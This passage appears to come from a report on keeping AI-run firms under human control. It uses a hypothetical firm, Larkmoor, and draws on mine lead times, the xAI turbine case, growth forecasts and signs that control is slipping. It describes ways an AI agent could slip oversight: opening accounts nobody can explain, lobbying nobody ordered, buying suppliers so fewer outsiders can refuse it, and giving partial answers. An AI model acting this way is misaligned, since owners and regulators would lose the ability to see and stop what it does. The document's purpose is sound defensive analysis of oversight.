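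| Operation | Mine-safety inspectors, workers and customers | Dispatching trucks and planning repairs |

The person who owns a field may not own the minerals beneath it. In the United States, earlier owners often kept the mineral rights when they sold the land, so Larkmoor might have to bargain with two owners over one field. An agent could search the records and draft both offers in an afternoon, but neither owner has to reply.

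Some stages also need a named professional. Canadian securities rules, for example, require a qualified person to take responsibility for a listed company's published ore estimates, and lenders often want something similar from private firms. An AI system could do most of the modelling, but the geologist who signs risks their career if the ore isn't there, so they have good reason to inspect the drill cores in person.

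People who live near a deposit can delay a mine for years. The Resolution copper project in Arizona lies on land that Native American tribes consider sacred. According to *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), a study from the data company S&P Global, a federal appeals court cleared the way for the project to take over the land in March 2026, and the project got approval for its final environmental study the same month. It still needs state permits for water, air and mine waste. Production was earlier expected to start by 2030, 35 years after the discovery, but the head of Rio Tinto's copper business now thinks it could be the mid-2030s. Ecuador's government licensed the Loma Larga gold mine in June 2025 and revoked the licence four months later, after farmers, Indigenous groups and local authorities protested.

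These opponents objected to a mine, not to how a company made its decisions. If neighbours welcomed a mine proposed by an AI-run firm, they would have no particular reason to ask who controlled the firm.

### How many years AI could save

The 232 projects in Manalo's study take an average of 16 years from discovery to production. The 203 mines already operating took an average of 14 years. The other 29 will take an average of nearly 30 years, based partly on S&P Global's own estimates of when they will open.

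Manalo describes that last figure as five times the lead time of the 1990s, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much mining has slowed. The study includes only mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened by 1999 took at most nine years. An earlier edition (Manalo 2024) is better evidence of a slowdown. Lead times averaged 17.9 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2023, compared with 12.7 years for those that opened 15 years earlier.

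The time it takes to develop a mine also varies by country. S&P Global (2025) put the average at 19.1 years in the US and 15.5 years worldwide. S&P Global (2024), which also counted mines that had not yet opened, put the US average at almost 29 years, second only to Zambia's 34.

The table shows what AI might change at a hypothetical mine that takes the average 16 years. The split is invented, but it separates work that someone could do at a desk from work that needs drills, seasons, meetings or concrete.

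| Stage | Total years | Analysis and paperwork | Years left without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and mineral rights | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Studies | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Environmental review and permits | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Finance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Construction and start-up | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 16 | 5 | 11 |

This mine would take 12 years if AI cut the analysis and paperwork by 80%, and 11 years even if AI did all of it instantly. Drillers would still have to bring up rock, biologists would have to survey the site in more than one season, and the public would need time to read the plans.

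But an overseer shouldn't treat 11 years as a minimum. Lead times ranged from six to 32 years among 127 mines that S&P Global studied earlier, so at least one mine opened within six years with people doing the paperwork. Averages also include years that a well-funded agent could skip, when the owner was short of money or waiting for a better metal price.

It could also buy an operating mine, as Larkmoor's agent first tried to do, and avoid nearly all of the 16 years. The remaining checks would be the seller, the bank, any official who must approve the permit transfer and, in some cases, a government review of foreign buyers. Pell should therefore worry more about a purchase than about a plan to explore.

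AI can also help find and measure deposits. KoBold Metals, a US company, uses machine learning to decide where to explore and drill. Earlier explorers had already found its best-known deposit, Mingomba in Zambia, so the project is better evidence that AI can help map deposits than that it can discover them. Faster discovery wouldn't shorten S&P Global's lead times, which start at discovery, but it could bring more projects to permitting offices at once.

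### How many people the sites still need

A mine that uses driverless trucks has fewer workers who could refuse an order or report a danger. In July 2026, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines, including some that were equipped to run without a driver but were not doing so. China had 3,843 of them.

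A year earlier the total was 3,832, with 2,090 trucks in China and 1,024 in Australia, according to GlobalData figures reported by Mining Technology. China's fleet grew by 84% in a year, while the rest of the world added only 99 trucks, or about 6%. The 2025 article included a forecast that the world total would approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the total passed 5,000 within a year. People's Daily (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, puts China's fleet at more than 4,000 at the end of 2025, which is higher than GlobalData's figure for the following July.

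The largest fleet of autonomous trucks at one site in 2025 was at the Baishihu coal mine in China, with 420 trucks. BHP had 360 across all its mines, and Rio Tinto had 305. Running a truck day and night takes roughly four drivers, so the Baishihu fleet could do the work of about 1,700 drivers.

People still do a lot of the work at these mines. Pitts, writing in the trade magazine Skillings, says that with remote centres the work shifts from driving trucks to supervising and dispatching the fleet and handling exceptions. Mines also need mechanics and blasting crews. Automation is further advanced in trucks than in most other equipment. An undated Mining Technology article estimates that only 4.2% of key mining machines were autonomous, ready to be autonomous or remotely operated.

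China had 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines at the end of 2025, and a mine with that label can still have people working in it. People's Daily describes a ride of about 40 minutes to the coal face at one of them, Jinjie in Shaanxi province, where a worker presses a button to start the cutting machine. The newspaper reported in January that Chinese ministries wanted machines to fill at least 30% of dangerous and heavy posts in coal mines by 2026. A mine could meet that target with people in up to 70% of those posts.

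Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has long let robots assemble other robots for weeks at a time with nobody on the factory floor, and the Chinese company Xiaomi advertises a phone factory that can run with the lights off. Such factories still need technicians to repair the machines and trucks to bring the parts. Pell thinks a nearly empty plant would be safe only if the few people left could stop it and knew whom to call.

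### Waiting for power and equipment

A factory usually takes much less time to build than a mine, and the slowest part is often the power supply or one piece of equipment. Suppose Larkmoor starts its permit application, orders kilns and requests a larger power connection for its second line on the same day. The application takes three months to write, and the decision takes another five. The kilns arrive after eight months, and the power company needs 24 months to provide the connection. If the agent writes the application overnight, the permit arrives three months sooner, but the line still won't have enough power until month 24. Faster paperwork brings the opening forward only if the paperwork would otherwise finish last.

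Equipment caused a similar wait at a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is building the plant to power a data centre across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. Officials took about seven months to permit 41 permanent gas turbines, but supply problems then delayed some of them, according to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026).

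xAI didn't wait for the permit or for the permanent turbines. It brought in temporary ones on trailers. A slow connection to the grid is therefore a weak check on a company that can afford to bring its own power.

### Turbines in Memphis and Southaven

An AI-run firm with enough money could order the same turbines as xAI, and xAI's use of them is unusually well documented. People run xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so this is not an example of AI escaping human control.

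Local business leaders announced xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024. Residents noticed gas turbines there, and that August the county health department found no permits for the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The Law Center represents xAI's opponents in court, so its account is partisan, but it also has photographic evidence. Aerial pictures taken for it in April 2025 showed 35 turbines. The mayor replied that only 15 were running. Thermal images then showed heat from more than 30.

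*Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that the county approved 15 turbines in July 2025 and that xAI had run as many as 35 before that. The law centre says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue.

By then xAI was expanding into Mississippi. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven on 16 July. The Mississippi order lists the date each temporary turbine arrived. The first three came on 1 August, and there were 18 by the end of the month. The law centre says the first public sign of the turbines came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

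Mississippi's environmental regulator already knew about the turbines and had told xAI in July that they needed no air permit, because they stood on trailers and each would stay for no more than a year. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its view that such machines do need permits, but Mississippi's officials maintained that the decision was theirs. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes drone footage, taken nearly two weeks later, that showed 15 unpermitted turbines running.

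The NAACP sued in April. The order's list shows 32 more turbines arriving after that, bringing the total to 69 in July, with a combined capacity of almost 1.8 gigawatts. In the order, signed on 30 July, xAI agreed to add no more, to report removals every two weeks and to retire each turbine by a set date. The state agreed that running the turbines had broken none of its rules and let 13 stay beyond their first year. Eleven were due to retire in August, and xAI had removed 11 by the 31st, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026). The schedule still allows 58 to run in early December and 42 in the new year.

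Federal judge Debra Brown has since rejected the exemption. On 30 October she ruled that the turbines are not exempt "mobile sources" and refused to dismiss the NAACP's case, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). xAI had argued that it relied on the state's advice, but the judge said the advice didn't bind the court. Her ruling is not a final judgment. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint as a separate violation, the penalties could reach about $3.4 million a day.

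The permanent plant is in a stronger legal position because the state's Permit Board upheld the permit for its 41 turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's AI chief had all asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. The governor and the Defense official argued that stopping the turbines would threaten national security. The court rejected the Justice Department's request on 19 October. In AI 2027, governments exempt AI-run industry from the usual rules in whole zones, whereas in Southaven xAI needed only a letter from one state regulator, and a private group had to go to court to challenge it.

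The same regulator also missed some building work. Rozier (2026), in *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, reports that xAI's subsidiary began construction on about 30 acres without the permits that protect streams from dirty runoff. Officials realised this at a meeting in July and visited the next day. Work at one of the two sites seemed to have started around the beginning of the year. The maximum fine is $25,000 a day, and the company has told investors it could owe up to $6.1 million. That is about 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to spend on a data centre there, so paying the fine would still be cheaper than waiting for a permit.

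More inspectors might have found the building work sooner, but they wouldn't have stopped the turbines, because the regulator knew about those and had allowed them.

### Choosing a lenient place

When officials in one place object, a company can look elsewhere. xAI moved just across a state line, and a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee letter quotes an xAI manager as planning to copy and paste what the company had done in Memphis. An AI agent could compare the exemptions in every state far more cheaply than a law firm could.

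Mines have to be where the ore is, but a buyer can still choose among deposits in different countries. Special economic zones can make that choice easier. Some have their own permitting offices, and an office set up to attract investors may ask few questions about who controls those investors.

Local opposition has less effect if a company can build elsewhere. US voters rejected many data-centre projects on 3 November 2026, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). In the week before the vote, Musk announced two more data centres in Southaven.

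Officials also need time to read what companies send them. Suppose a county office can review 20 applications a month, and AI-run firms start filing 60. After six months the office is 240 applications behind. Officials might then approve plans they have barely read, or companies might start building before they have a permit and hope to settle it later. The office could use AI to read the applications too, but somebody would still have to visit the sites. National regulators can't always make up for a weak local office. Floodlight reports that the EPA under the Trump administration has started a record low number of enforcement actions.

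### The case for faster permits

Slow permits delay supplies of materials that countries need. The lithium in today's batteries comes from deposits that companies discovered many years ago, and Manalo names permitting problems as the main cause of delay at mines due to open from 2026 onward. Some of the delay comes from offices asking for the same information twice, which adds no protection.

Many governments have therefore tried to speed up permitting. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. In 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures meant to finish some full statements for energy and mining projects in about 28 days. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act, in force since 2024, gives authorities 27 months to decide on a strategic mine and 15 months for a strategic processing plant. Manalo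 doubts that reforms alone will decide how long mines take, because communities and Indigenous groups will still influence the outcome.

In May 2026, the EPA also proposed letting companies start building parts of a polluting plant that don't emit anything, such as some cement pads, wiring and pipes, before they have an air permit. The existing rule prohibits building certain permanent parts without the permit, including foundations and underground pipes, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). The EPA argues that the parts it would allow pose no danger to health. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) notes that the permit requirements for the polluting equipment itself would stay the same. Virginia issued guidance in January on early construction at smaller pollution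 sources, including data centres' backup generators, according to Truthout.

Officials may find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has started building than if the site were still a field, even though the EPA is probably right that a cement pad harms nobody. Suppose Larkmoor spends $4 million on pads and pipes before its air permit arrives. If the state refuses the permit, the firm may go bankrupt and leave a half-built plant and unpaid builders. Pell would lose only what she had invested, and the agent has no savings to lose.

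The number of people who must approve a permit matters more for oversight than how many months they take. A reform can remove duplicate reports and still keep all of those people involved, but treating an office's silence as approval removes some of them. A fast permit could be a better check than a slow one if the application had to name a person who can overrule the AI agent, and an official had to speak to that person.

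### Signs at the site

Inspectors and lenders can look for evidence that the agent didn't write:

- *Heat, noise or power use that doesn't fit the declared plant.* Thermal cameras were what contradicted the mayor in Memphis.
- *Earthworks before a permit.* Dated satellite pictures can show when digging began, which the company's own records may not.
- *Orders for more equipment than the permit covers.* If Larkmoor has permission for two kilns and has paid deposits on six, someone should ask where the other four will go.
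- *Several small applications side by side.* US air rules treat neighbouring plants in the same industry as one source if they are under common control. If one agent manages three such plants with different owners, an official should ask who really makes the decisions.
- *A safety feed with missing data.* Chinese coal mines must send an alarm to a national system when too many people are underground. Visiting inspectors found in June that the Zhangji mine and its extension weren't sending these alarms, and the Huainan Emergency Management Bureau (2026) fined each 49,000 yuan. The monitoring system should itself have flagged the missing data.

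Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A firm may order spare kilns because it expects a later permit, or a sensor may have broken. The inspector should ask to see the contract or the broken sensor rather than accept an explanation by email.

A lender can limit the money at risk by paying out a construction loan in stages and sending an independent engineer to inspect the work before each payment. If Larkmoor borrows $10 million in five equal parts, the agent never has more than $2 million of the loan that the engineer hasn't checked against the work on the ground. The engineer should count the machines and speak to the builders without the agent on the call.

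An inspector can also ask the shift supervisor to stop one machine without the agent's help, preferably a conveyor, because stopping a hot kiln suddenly could crack its lining. If the supervisor doesn't know how or has to ask the agent for permission, the inspector should call Pell before leaving the site.

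## Estimating how fast an AI-run firm could grow

An inspector who visits Larkmoor once a year sees the plant as it is that day. The findings stay useful only while the plant stays roughly the same size. If the firm grows fast enough, most of the kilns there at the next visit will be ones no official has seen.

The doubling time of a growing stock, such as kilns or robots, is how long it takes to become twice as large. If a firm starts with N(0) kilns and has a doubling time of T months, then after t months it has

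N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T)

If a firm's plant doubles every 12 months, an inspector who visits yearly finds twice as much plant as on the last visit. If it doubles every six months, the inspector finds four times as much, and if it doubles every month, 4,096 times as much (2^12). No factory could keep doubling monthly for a year, but yearly visits stop working as a check at much slower growth rates.

If inspectors want a firm's plant to grow by no more than half between visits, they must return after about 0.58 doubling times, which is every seven months if the plant doubles yearly and every 18 days if it doubles monthly. Slow responses also leave time for growth. If a court takes three months to act on a bad report, a plant that doubles yearly will have grown by 19%, and one that doubles monthly will be eight times its size. Officials could visit whenever the number of kilns has grown by half,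 rather than on a fixed date, but they would still need enough inspectors.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that automated industry could eventually double in days or weeks. The title refers to growth in which automated industry builds more automated industry. Davidson and Hadshar, who work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe the work as a rough research note and are less confident in it than in their other research.

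AI will probably speed up AI research before industry, because developers have little data on physical tasks and a factory takes longer to build than a model takes to train. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that, if trends at the time continued, the amount of research AI can do would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human researchers. At 25-fold a year, it would double about every 11 weeks. An agent could therefore get much better at planning factories while the factories were still growing slowly.

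In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. It advises them as they work and reorganises whole plants around what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs.

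The threefold gain looks too high. In the third part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that plants in the top tenth of an industry get roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of such gaps to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Closing that third would raise average productivity by about 17%. The two estimates measure productivity differently, but with Binder's figure the whole first stage would yield less than a fivefold gain.

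In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Factories make parts for one another's machines until together they can produce everything they contain, including the robots, so no single robot has to copy itself. Growth can then compound because each new robot adds to the workforce that makes more robots.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines built on an atomic scale assemble other things. Small objects are quicker to make than large ones. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals. Nobody has built machines of this kind that could run an economy, so this stage is much more speculative than the others.

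Larkmoor could begin the first stage now by giving its eleven employees headsets. The employees could still refuse an order or call an inspector, which the robots in the second stage could not be relied on to do.

### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of a robot workforce in two ways. Both assume today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to direct it.

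One compares what factories own with what they produce. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, which gives six months to a year. They settle on a year or less, after allowing for the time it takes to build complex factories. (The note prints the dollar figures in billions, which must be a slip.)

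The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its purchase price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with expert direction, do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year (40,000 × 3 × 2). At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

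| Change to the calculation | Months for a robot to earn its price |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The robot costs $30,000 | 1.5 |
| The robot costs $150,000 | 7.5 |
| It works no faster than an average person | 10 |
| It works only eight hours a day because of repairs and charging | 15 |
| It works at half the speed of an average person | 20 |

The five-month estimate is too optimistic even on its own assumptions, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will last for years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their owners would have to pay for whole new factories just as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They put the first doubling at about a year in one place and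 at "a few years" in another.

Robot prices have since fallen below the range they used. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. At $13,500, the formula gives a payback time of about three weeks. Nobody is getting that return because the robots can't yet do a worker's job, so the result depends more on the robots' abilities than on their price.

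The stock of robots is also growing much more slowly than the estimates. Factories have more than four million industrial robots, and Davidson and Hadshar say that number most recently took six years to double. By their count, fewer than 100,000 humanoids had been made by 2025. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the research group Epoch AI thought makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

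### Why growth might speed up

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Costs in many industries fall as total production rises. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they looked at other sectors. Across the whole economy, total production has to double about three times before costs halve, while for computer chips a fifth of a doubling has been enough. They guess that robot production would have to double one to five times.

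Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The stock is 8 times its original size after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five and a quarter. If it had kept doubling once a year, it would be 38 times as large by then. The doubling time shrinks so quickly that the calculated stock becomes infinite after six years, so some physical limit must slow the growth before then.

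Davidson and Hadshar expect that limit to be energy. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power a hundred trillion robots as efficient as human bodies. They put the fastest plausible doubling time for machines at days or weeks, because rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions and fruit fly populations in days.

Their attempt to check this by extending the cost curves is weak. It assumes that costs keep falling in the same way while production rises a billionfold, and its most aggressive version gives a doubling time of less than a second. They also acknowledge that one kind of machine or building could hold back the rest if it improved more slowly.

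### A calculation for the whole economy

A factory's own accounts leave out the mines and power stations that supply it, which must also double. Binder includes these suppliers by using input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour and that production methods stay as they are today, then calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could reproduce everything it uses. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times, with each row adding an obstacle to the ones above it.

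| Included in the calculation | Months to double at today's working hours | Months to double working round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 14 | 10 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 |
| Delays of about six months for buildings and one for equipment | 18 | 14 |
| People consuming part of the output | 36 | 26 |

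This is stronger evidence than the robot's payback time. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy he models takes about a year to double because robots are a small part of what it has to build. Most of the effort goes into construction, machinery and metals.

Higher robot and computing costs would still slow growth enough for an inspector to notice. In Binder's figures, making the robots ten times as expensive and giving each worker's replacement ten times as much computing lengthens the round-the-clock doubling time from 11 months to 18. Binder writes, however, that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly.

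The first doubling would also be slower than later ones. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today but would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so industry would first have to build the factories that make machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy output as the best single measure of this change. With realistic delays and saving, energy output first doubles roughly four to five years after full automation. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. Officials might therefore have more time in the first few years than they would if output doubled every year.

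All of this depends on machines being able to replace human labour. A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, rightly objected that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder treats forecasts of slow growth as forecasts that full automation won't happen, and his tables can't show whether it will.

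### Weekly doubling and authoritarian states

In January 2026 Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling times on Forethought's podcast. According to the notes to *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they also considered whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage that could let one achieve industrial dominance even after losing the race to build human-level AI.

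If a firm's plant doubled every week, an inspector who came monthly would find about 20 times as much of it at each visit. Growth that fast could not last long, since a year of it, or 52 doublings, would multiply the stock by more than four quadrillion. Binder's later work gives the idea limited support. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that redesigning production around cheap robot labour, with existing or older methods, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. In the fourth, he designs a solar power system on paper, with panels that need to last only a year, and finds that it could double in roughly ten days to a month. But the design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder thinks robots and chips could be harder to multiply than power.

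An authoritarian state may have an advantage because it can hold down what its citizens consume. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines two automated economies of equal size, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. An authoritarian government may also find it easier to override landowners and neighbours who object to a plant. The podcast notes suggest that a country with double its rival's output could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Whether or not that figure is right, fear of such a lead could push democracies to waive their own permits, as in AI 2027.

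Holding down consumption doesn't guarantee good investment, though. A commenter on the podcast doubted that even a very capable AI could learn what people want without the information that prices provide. Lacking that information would be less of a problem for a government that wanted only drones and steel.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a scenario from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and growth eventually reaches 18% a year. That is nearly nine times the historical trend, but output would still take more than four years to double. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters for yearly inspections.

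| Estimate | Doubling time | What the inspector finds after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical growth in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | 34 years | 1.02 times as much |
| Korinek and Suh's scenario, after full automation | 4.2 years | 1.18 times |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, round the clock, with delays and consumption | 26 months | 1.4 times |
| Davidson and Hadshar, first doubling | 12 months | 2 times |
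| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, redesigned methods | 4 to 8 months | 2.8 to 8 times |

Economists who expect slow growth often point to things the economy needs but can't easily get more of. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), fast progress on some tasks cannot sustain overall growth while essential tasks lag behind. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this to physical work and shows that people would keep some jobs if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price.

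Suppose an electrician must certify every new production line, and the county has enough electricians to certify six lines a year. A firm that doubled its lines every year would go from one to two, four and eight. The next doubling would need eight new lines, but the firm could open only six. From then on it would grow by six lines a year, to 14, 20 and 26, however good its robots were.

Binder replies that automation frees people to do the tasks that remain. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then someone would probably have automated the rest. This argument is reasonable for tasks that people can learn quickly, but less convincing for Larkmoor, where training someone to run the kilns would take a year, or for a licence that officials deliberately grant slowly.

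Construction times matter more as growth speeds up, because money tied up in an unfinished plant could have been building other plants. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a simple formula for this:

g = r × e^(−gL)

Here r is the yearly growth rate with no delay, L is the delay in years between paying for a plant and running it, g is the growth rate that results, and e is about 2.718. If r is 0.8, the stock doubles in about 10 months with no delay. A two-year delay, like Larkmoor's wait for a power connection, lengthens that to 22 months. Even if the machines became twice as productive, the doubling time would fall only to about 15 months, because the delay would be the main limit on growth.

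In his calculations on permits, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory time entirely and that builders match the fastest construction on record. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. He also treats poorer ore mainly as a higher cost, which barely slows growth in his model because mining is only about 1% of output. But mines also take time to open, an average of 16 years from discovery to production. His fastest estimates therefore describe what could happen if officials spent no time checking projects.

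Energy is a tighter physical limit. Binder expects that quadrupling an economy's stock of buildings and machines would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. With solar power at the costs he projects for 2030, the economy he models would double in about 18 months instead of 11, not counting construction delays.

Chips may be another. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling advanced chip production every year could be very difficult because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder was sceptical but had not investigated it in detail.

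Another commenter asked who would buy the products, since people don't want a new car every other day. The reply was that automated factories can grow by building more factories, even if nobody wants what they make, and that rival states could spend more on weapons. This is possible, but people who still controlled the factories would presumably want to consume some of the output. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months. If an industry kept growing while hardly any of its output reached people, an overseer should ask who made that decision.

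Unreliable robots would slow growth too. Suppose 100 robots can build another 100 in a year, but half of the originals wear out in the meantime. The owner ends the year with 150, and at that rate doubling takes about 20 months instead of 12. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are far from being able to keep a kiln running for years.

History also gives some reason for doubt, since earlier transformative technologies did not cause explosive growth, as a participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* pointed out. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, note that AI differs from those technologies because an AI workforce can expand in a way that a human one can't. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automating research. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) emphasises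 that research is getting harder, with its productivity halving roughly every 13 years. That is a good objection to the idea that growth will keep accelerating, but a weak one to Binder's yearly doubling, which needs no inventions beyond the automation itself.

### One firm is not an economy

The estimates of yearly doubling apply to whole economies, or to a group of automated industries that makes everything it needs. They don't show how fast Larkmoor could grow, because it buys its kilns, salt and power from other companies and has to find buyers for its powder.

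A firm can grow faster than the economy by buying from others. Suppose Larkmoor has one production line, which earns $2 million a year, and a second would cost $8 million. If Larkmoor pays for the second line out of profits, it needs four years to double. If a bank lends three-quarters of the cost, Larkmoor needs only $2 million of its own, which it earns in one year, ignoring interest. The loan shortens the doubling time from four years to one without any improvement in Larkmoor's robots. Larkmoor could also double in an afternoon by buying a rival's plant, though this would not increase the number of kilns in the economy.

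Demand eventually limits how fast a firm can grow by selling to others. If Larkmoor makes a thousandth of the world's cathode powder, ten doublings would take its output past today's entire market. At one doubling a month, it would run out of customers before the inspector's yearly visit. To keep growing, it would have to move into other products or cut its prices, and competitors would notice either change.

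A small start is less of an obstacle for industries that can supply themselves. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives new investment from the rest of the economy. Total output doubles in about five years if that investment is 13% of national output each year, and in about twelve years if it is only 0.1%. A production web of AI-run firms trading mainly with one another could resemble this sector more closely than any one of them could alone.

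If Larkmoor bought its suppliers, including a mine, a kiln maker and a power plant, it would also depend less on other companies' schedules, and fewer outsiders could refuse its orders. An overseer should therefore look at what the firm has stopped buying from others as well as how many kilns it has.

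## Noticing trouble and stopping the firm

Suppose Larkmoor's bank notices regular payments to a second account in the company's name at another bank, and Pell has never heard of it. The agent says the account pays better interest, which is true. The bank could ring Pell, hold the next payment or go to court. It shouldn't start with court, because accounts like this are usually harmless, but if it waits for proof, the money may be gone.

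### Signs that control is slipping

Each sign in the table points to one of the three conditions of human control and to a check that doesn't rely on the agent, so the signs are more useful than a general feeling that something is wrong.

| Sign | Condition that may be failing | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An account, wallet or company that nobody can explain | Knowing what the firm does | Ask the other bank who opened the account and who can use it |
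| A fast-rising share of trade with other AI-run firms | Knowing what the firm does | Ring the largest counterparties and ask for a person who has read the contract |
| Lobbying that the owner did not order | Legal power to change or stop it | Ask the lobbyist who gave the instructions and what rule they want changed |
| A manager who agrees that a decision was wrong but can't reverse it | Being able to stop it in practice | Ask the manager to reverse a small decision while someone watches |

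Chin and colleagues list several ways the sensing part of control can fail, including reports that lack detail and indicators that lag behind events. Pell's one-page Friday summary has little detail and can reach her up to a week after the agent signs something. A daily list of new accounts, contracts and counterparties would be duller to read but show her more.

Lobbying is on the list because an agent trying to raise output has a reason to seek looser permits. If it persuades the county to drop a rule, an official can no longer refuse the next kiln, even though Pell's own rights appear unchanged. US firms that lobby on federal law generally have to name their clients in public quarterly reports, so Pell can search those for Larkmoor, but an email to a county planner usually doesn't appear in any register.

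Chin and colleagues also describe interventions that fail because they come at the wrong time or act in the wrong place. For example, a supervisor might cancel a night shift on the rota, but the agent could restore it an hour later from its production plan, which she has no access to.

A single warning sign is weak evidence that humans have lost control of a firm. Suppose they have lost control of 10 out of 1,000 AI-run firms, and an unexplained account turns up at 8 of those 10 and at 99 of the other 990. If an overseer investigated all 107 firms with such an account, about 7% would turn out to be beyond human control. If a second sign were equally common in each group and independent of the first within each group, about 39% of the firms with both signs would be beyond human control (6.4 ÷ 16.3). In practice the figure would be lower, because fast growth can produce several signs at once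 in a healthy firm.

The first response should therefore be small and easy to undo, such as a phone call to Pell and a short hold on unusual payments. A second sign of trouble, or a false answer on the call, would justify a stronger response.

### From switching off the model to dissolving the company

The table lists the main ways to stop a firm under US rules, in rough order of speed. The times are rough estimates and assume someone already has the evidence.

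| Means | Who can use it | What they need to show | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model or computing service | The owner, the AI developer or the cloud company | Nothing for the owner; usually a breach of terms for the others | Minutes |
| Freezing accounts | The bank, or a prosecutor or regulator with legal authority | Grounds in the account terms, or a link to a crime or another violation | Hours for the bank, days through a court |
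| Injunction | Anyone with a legal claim against the firm | A good case, and harm that money can't repair | Hours or days for a temporary order, weeks for a longer one |
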